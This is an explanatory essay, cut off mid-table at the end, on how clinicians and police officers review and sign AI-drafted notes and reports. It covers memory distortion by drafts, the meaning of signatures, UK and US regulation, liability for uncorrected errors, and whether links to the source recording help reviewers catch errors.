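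Scribes may also improve memory. Ten of the 17 Toronto doctors said they could listen and engage better when they didn't have to type, and people who pay more attention to a conversation ought to remember more of it. However, some doctors used the freed attention to order tests or look up records while the patient was talking. The chess players in the 2024 experiment were also doing something else while a conversation went on nearby, and they recalled about half as much of it as the people being addressed. A doctor who is ordering a blood test is still part of the conversation, so she would presumably remember more than they did. Researchers could find out whether scribes help or hurt memory overall by asking doctors to recall visits with and without a scribe and comparing their answers with recordings.

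### When the draft changes the memory

People who recall a conversation freely are usually accurate because they leave out what they aren't sure about. In the 2024 experiment, 95% of the ideas participants recalled were right, not counting commentary. People also seem to compensate for longer delays by reporting less, so they stay accurate even as they forget. With a draft, however, each statement is already on the page and stays there unless the signer is sure enough to remove it.

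The statement can also become part of what she remembers. In the misinformation effect, inaccurate information that a person receives after an event changes her memory of it. Loftus and Klemfuss (2023), in *Misinformation*, write that decades of research clearly support the effect. A witness may read a plausible detail, forget where it came from and later remember it as something she saw, even if nobody lied.

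Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, tested whether AI-written police reports can change what people remember about an incident. In their study, 432 people read an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident and, 24 hours later, an AI-generated report that was either accurate or contained misinformation. They then took memory tests and rated their perceptions of the incident.

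The misinformation significantly impaired participants' memory of the incident and influenced how they perceived it, especially if they strongly identified with the police. The comparison group also read an AI-generated report, so the errors caused these effects, not simply reading a second account. The effects occurred even though participants had read a correct account only a day earlier.

Spearing and colleagues also tested whether actively monitoring the report for errors or watching body-camera footage of the incident would reduce the harm. They found both safeguards largely effective, though they describe the protection as partial in their conference abstract, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (2026).

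The error-monitoring result supports trust in sign-off, because signers are supposed to look for errors. But the participants had only one report to check, while Dr Amin has a morning's worth, and complacency tends to set in after many good drafts. The footage is a safeguard only if the signer has a recording and opens it.

Unlike doctors and police officers, these participants had also only read about the incident, not lived through it. Dr Amin spoke to Mr Marsh, listened to his chest and decided on his treatment, which should give her a stronger memory and make her harder to mislead. People who have read two accounts of the same incident may also be especially likely to confuse them. But the participants had one dramatic incident to remember, while Dr Amin sees many patients with ordinary complaints. The experiment makes it plausible that a wrong draft could alter a signer's memory, but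 it can't show how often this happens in a clinic.

Footage may help less if the viewer has already read a misleading report, and a signer who opens a recording to check a draft has usually just read the draft. In *Believing is Seeing*, Jones, Crozier and Strange (2017) ran two experiments in which people watched body-camera footage, read an officer's report containing misleading information, or did both. The subtitle, "Biased Viewing of Body-Worn Camera Footage", reflects the concern that being told what a recording contains biases how people watch it.

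Software that talks to a witness may have a stronger effect than a written report. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, people who used a generative chatbot formed more than three times as many immediate false memories as a control group, and 1.7 times as many as people who answered a survey. The interaction misled them in 36.4% of their responses. A week later, they had as many false memories as before, and they were still more confident in them than the control group was in its own. A draft on a screen can't respond to what a person says, so its effect would probably be smaller. But the results after a week suggest that false memories may persist once formed.

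People can even miss changes to their own statements. In *Memory Blindness*, Cochran, Greenspan and colleagues (2016) showed participants slideshows of crimes and had them either report details or pick a suspect from a line-up. The researchers later showed them altered versions of their answers and tested their memory again. Most participants did not notice the changes, and their memories shifted to match the altered answers.

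These participants had a clear advantage over someone who signs an AI draft, because they had given the original answers themselves. Dr Amin never wrote a first version of Mr Marsh's note. She might be more suspicious of software than the participants were of a record of their own answers, but the draft is written as if she had written it, and "Smoking cessation advice given" looks like her own description of something she often does.

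If she accepts that line at half past twelve, she may later remember giving the advice. If someone asked her about the visit in the spring, she could honestly confirm that the note was right, and her answer would seem to support it. Stanley has the same worry about police reports, that the officer's memory and the recording will stop being separate pieces of evidence. The Oklahoma City sergeant who didn't remember hearing the colour of the suspects' car might come to remember it after reading his report several times, and he would feel just as sure even if the colour was wrong.

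### When the draft is right and the signer has forgotten

A draft can also bring back true memories. Brown-Schmidt and Benjamin explain that an accurate and distinctive reminder makes a person more likely to retrieve the right memory. With the right prompt, people can even tell the exact words of a conversation from a paraphrase, although they could not have produced those words unaided. If Mr Marsh's draft had mentioned the penicillin rash, Dr Amin would very likely have remembered him telling her about it. The low recall figures therefore underestimate how well she could judge the statements in the draft. They better indicate how well she could spot omissions, since a draft can't remind her of what it leaves out.

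Some clinicians value AI scribes for this reason. In *Evaluation of Socio‐Technical Mechanisms Shaping AI Scribe Documentation Failures*, Atiku, Owolanke and Olakotan (2026) analysed posts about scribes from clinicians' forums on Reddit. One contributor said they might have forgotten to include many details if the AI had not captured them. Another would rather remove extra information from a draft than overlook something important. This makes sense because people recognise details much more easily than they recall them. The contributors may not be typical, and the researchers could not verify their accounts.

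The recording often contains details that nobody would otherwise remember. In the 2024 experiment, only 12% of the ideas in a conversation were recalled by both participants, and 59% were recalled by neither. If Dr Amin rang Mr Marsh that evening to ask what he had told her, the two of them together might miss a good deal. A draft made from the recording could include some of what they missed.

Recordings can also correct what people do remember. *Law and (rec)order* describes a study in which 11 police officers wrote statements after a use-of-force training exercise, then amended them after watching footage from cameras in their eyewear. The statements became more accurate, though some errors remained. The officers had waited only about 15 minutes, and 11 people are too few to say how large the benefit is. But because the officers wrote first, anyone could compare what they remembered with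 what they changed. A signer who starts with an AI draft leaves no record of what she remembered before reading it.

Dr Amin therefore can't simply side with either her memory or the draft. If she clearly remembers telling Mr Marsh to take two tablets and the draft says one, she has good reason to correct it, since people are usually right about what they recall without prompting. A statement she doesn't remember at all is harder to deal with. A doctor in Huang and colleagues' study said of such a case that either the doctor hadn't heard the patient say it or the scribe had made it up, and "I guess it could be 50/50".

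The chance that an unfamiliar statement is false depends on how much of the visit the signing doctor remembers. Suppose a draft contains 20 true statements about what the patient said and one invented statement, which always seems unfamiliar. If the doctor recognises 90% of the true statements, two of them will seem unfamiliar along with the invented one, so each unfamiliar statement has a one in three chance of being false. If she recognises only half, ten true statements will seem unfamiliar, and the chance falls to one in 11. The more she forgets, the more statements she has to look up, and the less likely each is to be false.

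## What a signature declares and what rests on it

Dr Amin doesn't have time to look up every line she can't remember, so at half past twelve she signs Mr Marsh's note with several of them unchecked. Whether that makes her signature a false statement depends on what it declares. A signature on a draft can have at least four meanings:

- "I have read this." Dr Amin could say so honestly, even with all four mistakes still in the note.
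- "I have compared it with the source." She couldn't say this, because she never opened the transcript.
- "It is true as far as I recall." She could say this if she had forgotten what dose she gave him.
- "I answer for it." She could say this about a note she had never opened, because it is a promise to accept the consequences and doesn't describe anything she has done.

The statement about memory could mean that Dr Amin remembers everything in the note, or only that nothing in it contradicts what she remembers. If she isn't sure whether she told Mr Marsh to stop smoking, the statement is true of the line about smoking advice only in the second sense. A declaration that a note is true also doesn't cover what the note leaves out, so she could correct every false sentence and still sign a note that omits a penicillin allergy.

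The doctor at the urgent-care clinic can't tell which of these Dr Amin meant. Dr Amin's promise to answer for the note might help Mr Marsh's lawyer, but it is no use to a colleague about to prescribe Mr Marsh amoxicillin, a kind of penicillin.

### Signatures before AI scribes

Long before AI scribes existed, doctors signed text that other people had typed. Some letters carried the stamp "dictated but not read", which meant that the doctor took responsibility for the letter without checking the typing. Guidelines for hospital inspectors from Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, rule out any system in which a physician authenticates an entry in a hospital record before being able to review it, for example because nobody has typed it yet. Malpractice insurers have also advised against the stamp, since it doesn't excuse an error and shows that the doctor never looked for one.

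The next reader could at least see from the stamp what the signer had not done. If Mr Marsh's note carried one, the urgent-care doctor would have good reason to ask him about allergies again.

When a human scribe sat in on a visit and typed the note, the physician signed a much stronger declaration. In a common version, the physician states that she personally performed the services described, that the scribe recorded them in her presence, and that the record is "accurate and complete". "Complete" covers omissions, which most other wordings do not. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, once expected the physician to sign before she and the scribe left the patient care area, because other staff might already be using the note. Dr Amin would have broken that rule, since she signs eleven patients later.

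Medicare requires less. It treats a physician's signature on a scribed note as affirming that the note adequately documents the care. The same rule applies to AI scribes, and the physician doesn't have to record who or what wrote the entry.

Medicare has been stricter about teaching hospitals, where a resident may examine the patient and write the note while a senior physician bills for the visit. Its claims manual lists countersignatures that don't justify payment, including "Agree with above" and "Seen and agree", because they don't show whether the senior physician was present or took part in the patient's care. An acceptable statement describes what the physician did, for instance that she saw the patient, reviewed the resident's note and agrees with it except on one point, which she names. In 1995 the University of Pennsylvania's physician practice paid $30 million to settle federal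 allegations about this kind of billing. Medicare now lets physicians verify other people's notes without rewriting them, but the teaching physician still has to take part in the care.

A similar statement for AI drafts might read "I checked the medicines and allergies against the transcript and the rest from memory." The next reader would then know which parts of the note to trust most.

The closest older equivalent to an AI draft is probably the copied-forward note, which a doctor makes by editing the text from an earlier visit. The signature looks the same as on a new note, whether or not the doctor checked the old text. In September 2012 the US health secretary and attorney general wrote to hospital associations that "false documentation of care is not just bad patient care; it's illegal". Medicare's contractors have refused to pay for services documented in "cloned" notes, because identical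 text can't show what happened on a particular day. AI scribes use new wording for each draft, so a payer who looked for repeated text would not find the drafts that doctors signed without checking.

Payers developed most of these rules to check whether a doctor had provided the service billed. They had much less reason to care about a halved dose of paracetamol, which would not change what they owed.

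### Review and the law on medical devices

In Britain, a clinician's review also affects whether an AI scribe is regulated as a medical device. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) explained the distinction in *Ambient voice technology-enabled products*, published on 29 July 2026. A scribe that only summarises a conversation, for a clinician to review and correct before the summary enters the record, is not a device, because the MHRA considers its purpose administrative. An agent is a device if it finalises the record without review, works out which tests the patient needs and orders them.

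That example combines unreviewed records with medical decisions, so it leaves open whether a scribe that only saves unreviewed notes would count as a device. The law firm Bristows, in *New MHRA guidance on regulation of Ambient Voice Technology (AI Scribes)*, thinks it probably would, because a product without a human check is hard to describe as mere administrative help. If Bristows is right, Dr Amin's sign-off helps keep her scribe outside device law. How carefully she reviews the draft doesn't affect the scribe's status, but the MHRA would regulate an identical product as a device if its maker advertised that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning".

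The MHRA also ranks warnings as the weakest way to reduce a risk and expects manufacturers to try better design first. A message telling Dr Amin to check the draft before signing is a warning. But as Bristows notes, the MHRA has no jurisdiction over software that isn't a device, so it can't enforce this expectation against the maker of an ordinary scribe. Suppliers to the NHS must still meet a separate clinical safety standard.

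The Royal College of Physicians objects that these tools do more than transcribe, because they select which information is important enough to include. Mr Marsh's draft supports this argument. Its omission of the penicillin rash could affect which antibiotic he receives next, even though the software made no recommendation. The College expects that individual clinicians and trusts, the organisations that run NHS hospitals, will now bear more responsibility for such errors.

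The College calls the guidance a departure from earlier NHS policy, which required suppliers to register their products as Class I devices, the lowest-risk class, to join an approved list. Mills & Reeve's *AVT* (2026), another law firm's commentary, describes it as a clarification of how the MHRA already applied the law. Both can be right, since the NHS had set a stricter condition than the MHRA thought the law required.

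Only devices in Class IIa and above need certification from an outside body, so dropping that condition may matter less than the College fears. But makers of any medical device must monitor it after sale and report serious incidents, which could reveal errors that individual signers miss. Even before the new guidance, the MHRA's incident scheme had received only five reports about these tools in a 12-month period, according to Health Service Journal figures relayed by Patient Safety Learning. Experts told the journal that many providers didn't know about the scheme or were too busy to use it.

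### What the NHS asks of the person who signs

NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* makes the clinician "responsible and accountable" for the accuracy of what enters the record. She has to check the notes every time, soon enough for the review to be meaningful, and correct any mistakes before the text enters the record. If the scribe has translated the conversation, someone who understands the other language may also need to check the translation.

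NHS England suggests ending letters with a line stating that a scribe helped to write the letter and that the professional who reviewed it "takes responsibility for the content". The line doesn't mention the recording or the clinician's memory.

Once a professional signs off a summary as "accurate and adequate for its purposes", the organisation may also delete the recording and transcript, unless it needs them to monitor the tool's safety and accuracy. In NHS England's model script, the clinician tells the patient at the start that she will delete the recording after checking the notes. If Dr Amin followed the script, declaring the note accurate would lead her to delete the only evidence that could prove her wrong. Mr Marsh has a right to a copy of the recording while it exists, and requesting one would pause the deletion, but he would have to know that he had a reason to ask.

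Organisations have duties too. On the day the MHRA published its guidance, the two bodies wrote to NHS leaders in *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026). They asked boards to make sure that staff receive training, incident reporting is clear and someone considers the risk of automation bias. Contracts should give the organisation the right to audit suppliers and to respond when the underlying AI model changes. *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* calls for continuing audits of clinical documentation. Neither document sets a minimum time for review, so a trust could train its doctors and hold its audits but still give doctors only a lunch hour to review a morning's notes.

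The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which investigates patient safety in England, opened an inquiry into these tools in August 2026. One of the three questions in *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals* is how people understand accountability for the technology's safety, locally and nationally. HSSIB expects to report in summer 2027. The inquiry focuses on adult hospital care, so it may reveal little about general practice.

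### What a police officer verifies

A police report can affect someone's liberty within hours. Ferguson (2025) explains in *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports* that the report is often the only official account of an incident, and that it influences charging, pretrial detention, plea bargains and sentencing. He is most concerned about misdemeanours and low-level felonies, where there may be little further investigation. In such cases, an officer who declares that he is willing to testify to his report will seldom have to, because most defendants plead guilty.

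Utah passed the first state law on AI-written police reports, *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (Utah Legislature, 2025). Since May 2025, the law has required each such report to include a disclaimer and the author's certification that he has "read and reviewed" it for accuracy. An officer who reads his report carefully but misses an error can still certify this truthfully.

California's Senate Bill 524, which took effect in January 2026, asks for more. AGORA's *California SB 524* reproduces the text, which contains five main requirements:

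- The report must name each AI program used and state prominently that AI wrote all or part of it.
- The officer must sign to verify that he reviewed the contents and that the facts are "true and correct".
- The agency must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the report.
- For the same period, it must keep an audit trail that identifies the user and any footage behind the report.
- The AI vendor may not share, sell or otherwise use the agency's data, apart from a few permitted purposes.

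The verification in California can cover details the officer doesn't remember. If an officer's draft there mentioned a car colour that he didn't remember hearing, as the Oklahoma City sergeant's did, he could verify it by replaying the footage. The law doesn't explicitly require him to open the footage, although he can't honestly verify such a detail without it. Like most of these wordings, "true and correct" covers only the facts in the report, so an officer could sign a report that omitted a suspect's explanation.

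Under the same law, only the signed report counts as the officer's statement. If the first draft contains a mistake that is later corrected, a defence lawyer presumably can't present it as an earlier version of the officer's story. The lawyer may still be able to compare the first draft with the final report to see what the officer changed. According to LegiPlex's summary, an April 2025 version of the bill would have required agencies to keep every draft.

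California's rules preserve nearly everything researchers would need to measure how often signers catch errors, whereas NHS England's guidance lets organisations discard the recording.

### What Axon's software records

An officer who signs Draft One's acknowledgement confirms that he has reviewed and edited the draft. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) gives the default wording, in which he also declares that he believes the report to be "an accurate representation of my recollection of the reported events" and is willing to testify to its accuracy. Departments can change this wording. The audit log records his signature as a "liability disclosure", which describes its purpose more openly than the statement does.

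Other settings fit poorly with a statement about recollection. A department can let officers generate drafts from any footage they have permission to access, including footage from other people's cameras, so an officer might sign a statement that he recalls events he never saw. By default, new user roles can read transcripts and generate drafts but can't view video or hear audio. People in those roles can't check a draft against the recording unless an administrator changes their permissions. Officers can also copy up to half of a draft, 250 characters at a time, before the software prompts them to sign anything.

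Axon offers departments two optional tools to make officers read draft reports. One inserts absurd sentences, such as a claim that an international spy network consisted of highly trained squirrels, and blocks the report until the officer removes them. This tests whether he has looked at the text, but he can find the sentences without knowing anything about the incident. The other tool requires him to change at least 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the words. Moving words around counts as a change, so he could meet the requirement without correcting anything. An officer with an accurate draft would have to alter it anyway. EFF found that a software bug had allowed officers to get around the safeguards on at least three occasions.

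Utah's Senate voted 28 to 0 in February 2026 for a bill that would have required agencies to publish which of these settings they enforce. FastDemocracy's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026) records no House vote on it, and the Senate filed it away in March.

When California passed its law, EFF pointed out that departments couldn't comply using Draft One because the software didn't keep its drafts. Axon has since added an option, off by default, that saves the unedited draft but not the officer's later versions. Officers can also type or dictate details before the software writes anything, and Axon doesn't store what they entered. If the saved draft mentions a threatening gesture, a lawyer may not be able to tell whether the officer supplied it or the software inferred it from the audio.

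Disclosure can help police departments keep track of AI-drafted reports. When EFF asked for lists of these reports, the police in Lafayette, Indiana, replied that they couldn't produce one. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, requires a disclosure in the text, so it searched for that phrase and found more than 3,000 reports from about four months.

### Prosecutors who refuse the drafts

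Some prosecutors don't think an officer's signature is enough. In September 2024, the prosecutor's office in King County, which includes Seattle, told police in a memo that it would not accept any narrative written with AI. In the memo, which GeekWire published, senior prosecutor Daniel Clark describes an otherwise excellent report that mentioned an officer who wasn't at the scene. Clark expects officers to miss errors like this when they review a lot of material on a deadline.

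His main worry is what happens if the officer swears in court that the report is accurate and the defence proves that it isn't. If the officer blames the software, he has no draft to show that the mistake began there. US prosecutors have to tell defendants about evidence that damages a police witness's credibility, so an officer who can't show that the mistake was an honest oversight may have trouble testifying in later cases.

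Axon replied that its safeguards require an officer to edit, review and approve every report. That doesn't answer Clark's objection that officers would review the reports and still miss errors. Saved drafts would now address part of his concern, because they could show where a mistake came from, but they wouldn't help the officer notice it before signing.

A ban also depends on officers admitting they used AI, since experienced supervisors couldn't identify AI-drafted reports by reading them. Axios' *Seattle watchdog urges police to set AI policy* (2025) describes a Seattle police sergeant who acknowledged using AI tools to help write internal reports. A complaint brought the case to light, and the department had no AI policy of its own at the time.

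In Arizona, disclosure itself seems to have affected a case. Henderson (2026) reported in November, in *Judge releases DUI suspect after reading AI-assisted police report disclosure*, that a judge released a drink-driving suspect after learning that the arresting officer had used AI to write the report, and found no probable cause for the arrest. *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives* (Grigg, 2026) describes an email about AI disclosures that the Maricopa County prosecutor's office had sent to police agencies, which the local television station ABC15 obtained later that month. One ruling can't show how other judges will react. But if judges reject reports because of the disclosure, however well the officer reviewed them, officers will have a reason to leave the disclosure out.

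Defence lawyers can test a signature in a different way, by cross-examining the officer. Resch, in *Generative Suspicion*, relays questions Ferguson suggests, such as what source material the officer consulted, how long he spent comparing the draft with the recording and what discrepancies he found. These questions concern comparison, the one meaning that none of the wordings above expressly includes.

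| Signature | Read it | Compared it with the source | True as far as the signer recalls | Answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Dictated but not read" | No | No | No | Yes |
| Human scribe attestation | Implied | No | Yes, and complete | Yes |
| Medicare teaching-physician statement | Yes | No | Agrees with the resident's findings | Yes |
| Copied-forward note | Implied | No | Implied | Yes |
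| NHS England's closing line | Yes | Not stated | Not stated | Yes |
| Utah certification | Yes | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| California verification | Yes | Not stated | Facts are true, however the officer knows them | Yes |
| Axon's default statement | Yes | Not stated | Yes | Yes, in court if needed |

### Who pays for an uncorrected error

Suppose the urgent-care doctor relies on Mr Marsh's note and gives him amoxicillin, and he has a severe reaction. Dr Amin is the obvious person to blame because she signed the note, but someone else may have to compensate him. NHS England calls liability for AI products "complex and largely uncharted". It warns trusts and GP practices that they may have a non-delegable duty of care, which would leave them liable to the patient even if someone else made the mistake. They could then try to recover the money from the supplier, so NHS England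 urges them to set out each party's responsibilities in the contract. Dr Amin could still face questions from her professional regulator, even if someone else compensates Mr Marsh.

In the United States, a false note can also support a false bill. Under the federal False Claims Act, submitting a false claim with reckless disregard for the truth counts as doing so "knowingly", even without intent to deceive. A doctor who routinely signed notes without reading them could therefore find it hard to argue that she didn't know what they contained.

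Few courts have considered false statements in AI-drafted notes. Jose Saucedo sued the health system Sharp HealthCare in a proposed class action filed in San Diego in November 2025. He alleges that a clinic recorded his visit with an AI scribe without his consent, and that his notes falsely stated that he had been informed and had agreed. His claims are based on California privacy law, not on harm from treatment. If the allegation is right, a signer could easily have missed the false sentence about consent, because it is routine and describes something the signer was supposed to do. The same sentence could also appear falsely in thousands of notes signed by doctors.

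There are still good reasons to hold the signer responsible. English courts have long held that a contract generally binds people who sign it, even if they haven't read it, because otherwise nobody could rely on a signature. The comparison is imperfect, since someone who signs a contract unread mainly risks her own money, whereas Dr Amin risks Mr Marsh's health.

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued on economic grounds that the law should place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. This "cheapest cost avoider" has a reason to take precautions that cost less than the harm they prevent. For the paracetamol dose, that person is probably Dr Amin. She chose the dose, sees the draft before anyone else, and could correct it in a few seconds if she remembered what she told him. The software's maker has no independent way of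 knowing what she meant.

The penicillin allergy is different because it played no part in her decisions and the draft contains no statement about it for her to correct. If a scribe drops an allergy in one visit in 500, a group of 100 doctors who each see 20 patients a day would lose four allergies a day over 2,000 visits. Searching each transcript for allergies for one minute would take the group 2,000 minutes a day, or more than eight hours for each allergy recovered.

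Now suppose the maker adds an allergy heading that stays blank when the software finds nothing to put there. If a tenth of notes have a blank, including the four with a dropped allergy, doctors need to search only 200 transcripts, which takes 50 minutes for each dropped allergy. The maker can therefore cut the time needed to avoid the error tenfold, but Dr Amin can't add the heading herself unless the product lets her. If the clinic has already deleted the transcript, she can't recover the allergy from it.

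In a 1972 article with Jon Hirschoff, Calabresi asked instead who is best placed to weigh the cost of accidents against the cost of avoiding them, and to act on the answer. For many errors in AI drafts, this test points to the clinic or the maker. The clinic decides how long to keep recordings and how many patients Dr Amin sees in a morning. The maker can find out which errors recur across thousands of notes, while she sees only her own.

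A court could divide the cost by type of error, so that the signer paid for mistakes about her own decisions and the clinic or maker paid for those she could not realistically have noticed. To do that, the court would need to know what the recording contained. In criminal cases, Resch urges defence lawyers to seek an adverse inference when an agency can't produce its drafts and logs, which lets the court assume the missing material would have hurt the agency's case. A similar rule in medicine would give clinics a reason to keep recordings longer, though patients would lose some of the privacy that deletion now gives them.

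## Whether links to the recording make checking practicable

If the clinic has kept the recording of Mr Marsh's visit, Dr Amin can check the draft against it before she signs. The main obstacle is time. Replaying twenty 15-minute visits takes five hours. Reading the transcripts would take about three hours, which is still too long for a lunch hour. People speak at roughly 150 words a minute in conversation, so twenty visits produce about 45,000 words. *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* estimates that it would take 3.1 hours to read a similar amount, the 44,589 words in 248 AI drafts.

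Clinicians spend much less time than this on drafts. O'Kane and colleagues report a mean of 4.5 minutes per draft in simulations. In *Evaluating Patient and Professional Satisfaction and Documentation Time Reduction*, a small test in primary care, revising the draft took 15.2% as long as the consultation. *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, another simulation, found that documentation took 11.2% of the encounter with an AI scribe and 36.3% without one. The table applies these figures to 15-minute visits.

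| Task | One visit | Twenty visits |
|---|---|---|
| Replay the recording | 15 minutes | 300 minutes |
| Read the transcript | 9.4 minutes | 188 minutes |
| Edit the draft, at the mean from simulations | 4.5 minutes | 90 minutes |
| Revise the draft, at 15.2% of the visit | 2.3 minutes | 46 minutes |
| Do all documentation with a scribe, at 11.2% of the visit | 1.7 minutes | 34 minutes |
| Read the draft once | 45 seconds | 15 minutes |

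Even 90 minutes is more than Dr Amin has at lunch. Scribes save doctors an average of about 39 seconds per visit, so any extra checking that takes longer would cancel the time saved. If she needs ten seconds to open a link and read the passage behind it, she has time for about four links per note. If the draft contains 16 statements and one is wrong, four links chosen at random would include the wrong statement only a quarter of the time. A workable design has to make each check quick and help her choose what to check.

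### What happens when she clicks

In a source-linked draft, the signer can trace each statement to the passage of the recording or transcript behind it. At least one AI scribe already offers this. According to Abridge's *Verify a Note With Linked Evidence*, the clinician highlights text in the note, and the software highlights the corresponding passage in the transcript. Double-clicking the passage plays the original audio, which matters because the transcript may be wrong too. If Dr Amin highlighted "Paracetamol 500 mg up to four times daily", she could, within a few seconds, hear herself say "two tablets".

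Software can create such links after it has written the summary. Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman (2026), in *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface*, describe a system for summaries of patients' past medical notes. It splits the notes into sentences and uses a language model to turn every sentence into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. The system then compares each summary sentence, *a*, with each sentence in the original note, *b*, by calculating their cosine similarity:

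similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The numerator multiplies the two lists item by item and adds up the results, and the denominator adjusts for their lengths. A score of 1 means the lists point in exactly the same direction. The system links each summary sentence to the highest-scoring sentence in the note and marks the match as verified if it scores at least 0.70. When the clinician clicks the summary sentence, the note opens beside it with the matching sentence highlighted.

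Two sentences can score highly because they are about similar things, even if one doesn't support the other. "Take one tablet four times a day" and "take two tablets four times a day" would probably score well above 0.70. The system also shows only one source sentence per statement, which suits written notes better than conversation. If Dr Amin asks whether Mr Marsh has had a fever and he answers "last night, yes", the reviewer needs both sentences to check the statement.

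Alternatively, the software can record where each fact came from before it writes anything. *Attributable by Construction* (2026) describes a system that does this for summaries of several documents. It extracts claims along with their locations, groups equivalent claims, selects the ones to include, rewrites them as a summary and checks the result. Every sentence in the summary then has a link, but the linked passage may not support it. The system may misread the passage, supply the wrong person or date when it rewrites a claim, or merge two claims that differ slightly. It may also link to the wrong occurrence of the same words. A patient may say "no" thirty times during a medical visit, and a link to the wrong "no" would look as convincing as the right one.

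### Why an omission has no link

The draft doesn't mention Mr Marsh's penicillin rash, so Dr Amin has no statement about it to click on. She could open every link in the note, find that every passage supports its statement, and still sign a note without the allergy.

Links would still help with hallucinations, which are an important class of error. O'Kane and colleagues report that in one evaluation, 44% of hallucinated sentences could have caused major harm if left uncorrected, compared with 16.7% of omissions. But omissions were more common, affecting 3.45% of transcript sentences, while hallucinations affected 1.47% of note sentences.

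Abridge also lets clinicians search the transcript by keyword, which can reveal an omission if the clinician knows what to look for. Dr Amin might routinely search for "allergy". But Mr Marsh said that penicillin gave him a rash, so the search could find nothing and leave her more confident. A search for "penicillin" would find the remark, but she would have to think of searching for it.

A designer could also reverse the links and shade every transcript passage that no statement in the note relies on. The rash would then be shaded, but so would greetings, repetitions and small talk. Since a 168-word draft condenses more than 2,000 words of conversation, most of the transcript would probably be shaded. Ranking facts by clinical weight, as Huang and colleagues propose, could make this manageable. If the software listed the facts it found in the conversation, including those it left out of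 the draft, a signer could see an omission and click on it.

Links to the recording don't help reviewers check information that was never in it, such as Dr Amin's chest examination or, in *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026), what therapists learned by watching and handling their patients.

### Faster checking and misplaced trust

Earlier experiments suggested that links to the source help readers check generated text. In *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (2023), a language model wrote text with references to the fields of a data table, so readers could see where each value came from. Readers took an average of 1.98 minutes to decide whether a text was correct, compared with 2.50 without the references, and felt slightly more confident. In *Traceable Text* (2024), Kambhamettu, Flores and Head linked phrases in summaries of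 medical records to the original text. Readers answered questions about the records faster, and their answers were much more accurate where the summary contained a hallucination.

A later experiment found that a similar aid made people faster but worse at catching errors. In *HoT* (2025), a language model tagged the important facts in a question and again where it used them in its answer, and readers saw the tags as highlights. Sixty-three students judged whether answers to arithmetic and reading questions were correct. Each student saw ten answers, either all with highlights or all without, and had up to two minutes for each.

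| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 47 seconds | 62 seconds |
| Correct answers that students accepted | 84.5% | 78.8% |
| Wrong answers that students caught | 54.8% | 72.2% |

The highlights apparently made both right and wrong answers look trustworthy. Results varied widely between students, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. Students also had to judge the reasoning in each answer, whereas a signer mostly has to judge whether a statement matches what someone said.

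Whether this is an improvement depends on how serious a missed error is. Suppose the same rates applied to 1,000 statements from medical notes, of which 15 were wrong. With highlights, signers would wrongly doubt about 153 sound statements instead of 209, so their overall accuracy would rise. But they would miss about seven of the 15 errors instead of four. A missed error could harm a patient, whereas Dr Amin can settle a needless doubt in a few seconds by checking the transcript.

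Students with highlights were faster, though, and could judge about 76 answers an hour, compared with 58 for students without them. Half the answers were wrong, so both groups would catch about 21 errors an hour. If Dr Amin has time to check only part of each note, links might let her check more of it and catch as many errors per minute as before. If she would check the same statements either way, with links she would finish sooner but miss more errors.

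Links can also increase trust even when nobody opens them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) showed people answers from a commercial chatbot with zero, one or five citations. People trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random. Those who checked the citations trusted the answers less, though people who were already suspicious may have been more likely to check. The experiment didn't measure whether people noticed errors, but a random citation is no evidence that an answer is right, so the extra trust was unjustified.

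The quality of the linked passage seems to matter. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) compared two ways of finding supporting passages with giving people no passages. Its eight participants often resorted to keyword search when they had no passage or a poor one. Searching is slower, but a signer who searches the transcript may find something the draft omits.

Doctors like having links, but there is little evidence that they use them well. Parambath and colleagues tested their system with 46 medical students, residents and attending physicians, who gave it an average usability score of 86 out of 100. The researchers, some of whom work for the company Abstractive Health, did not measure how long checking took or how many errors participants caught. The participants were also reading about unfamiliar patients, so they had no memory of a visit to compare with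 the summary.

In *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* (Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2025), eight physicians answered 19 questions about each of eight patients with heart failure, using either the full record alone or the record and an AI summary with references. The summaries made no significant difference to time (9.5 minutes with them, 10.3 without) or accuracy (86.7% with, 88.1% without). When physicians had a summary, they relied on it exclusively for 69.5% of the questions, although they said they valued the references. The references were at the bottom of the summary, and some physicians wanted them to appear when they hovered over the text instead. The study compared having a summary with not having one, so it can't isolate the effect of the references.

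None of these experiments involved people signing AI notes of their own conversations. In the police-report experiment by Spearing and colleagues, watching body-camera footage largely protected people's memories from a wrong report, but a link plays only a few seconds of a recording, and only if the signer clicks it. To find out whether links help signers, researchers could plant errors in scribe drafts, give the links to half of the clinicians, and count the errors left in each group's signed notes.

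### Choosing where to look

*Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (2026) points out that citations in products such as ChatGPT and NotebookLM give users access to the source but don't indicate which statements are most likely to be wrong. Fox and colleagues offer such guidance for AI scribes by naming five places in the note to read closely before signing, based on the errors in their audit. The last column shows how many findings in the corresponding groups their reviewing models rated highly important.

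| Where to look | What to ask | Highly important findings |
|---|---|---|
| Allergies and medicines | Does the note match what people said, including the doses? | 71 of 111 |
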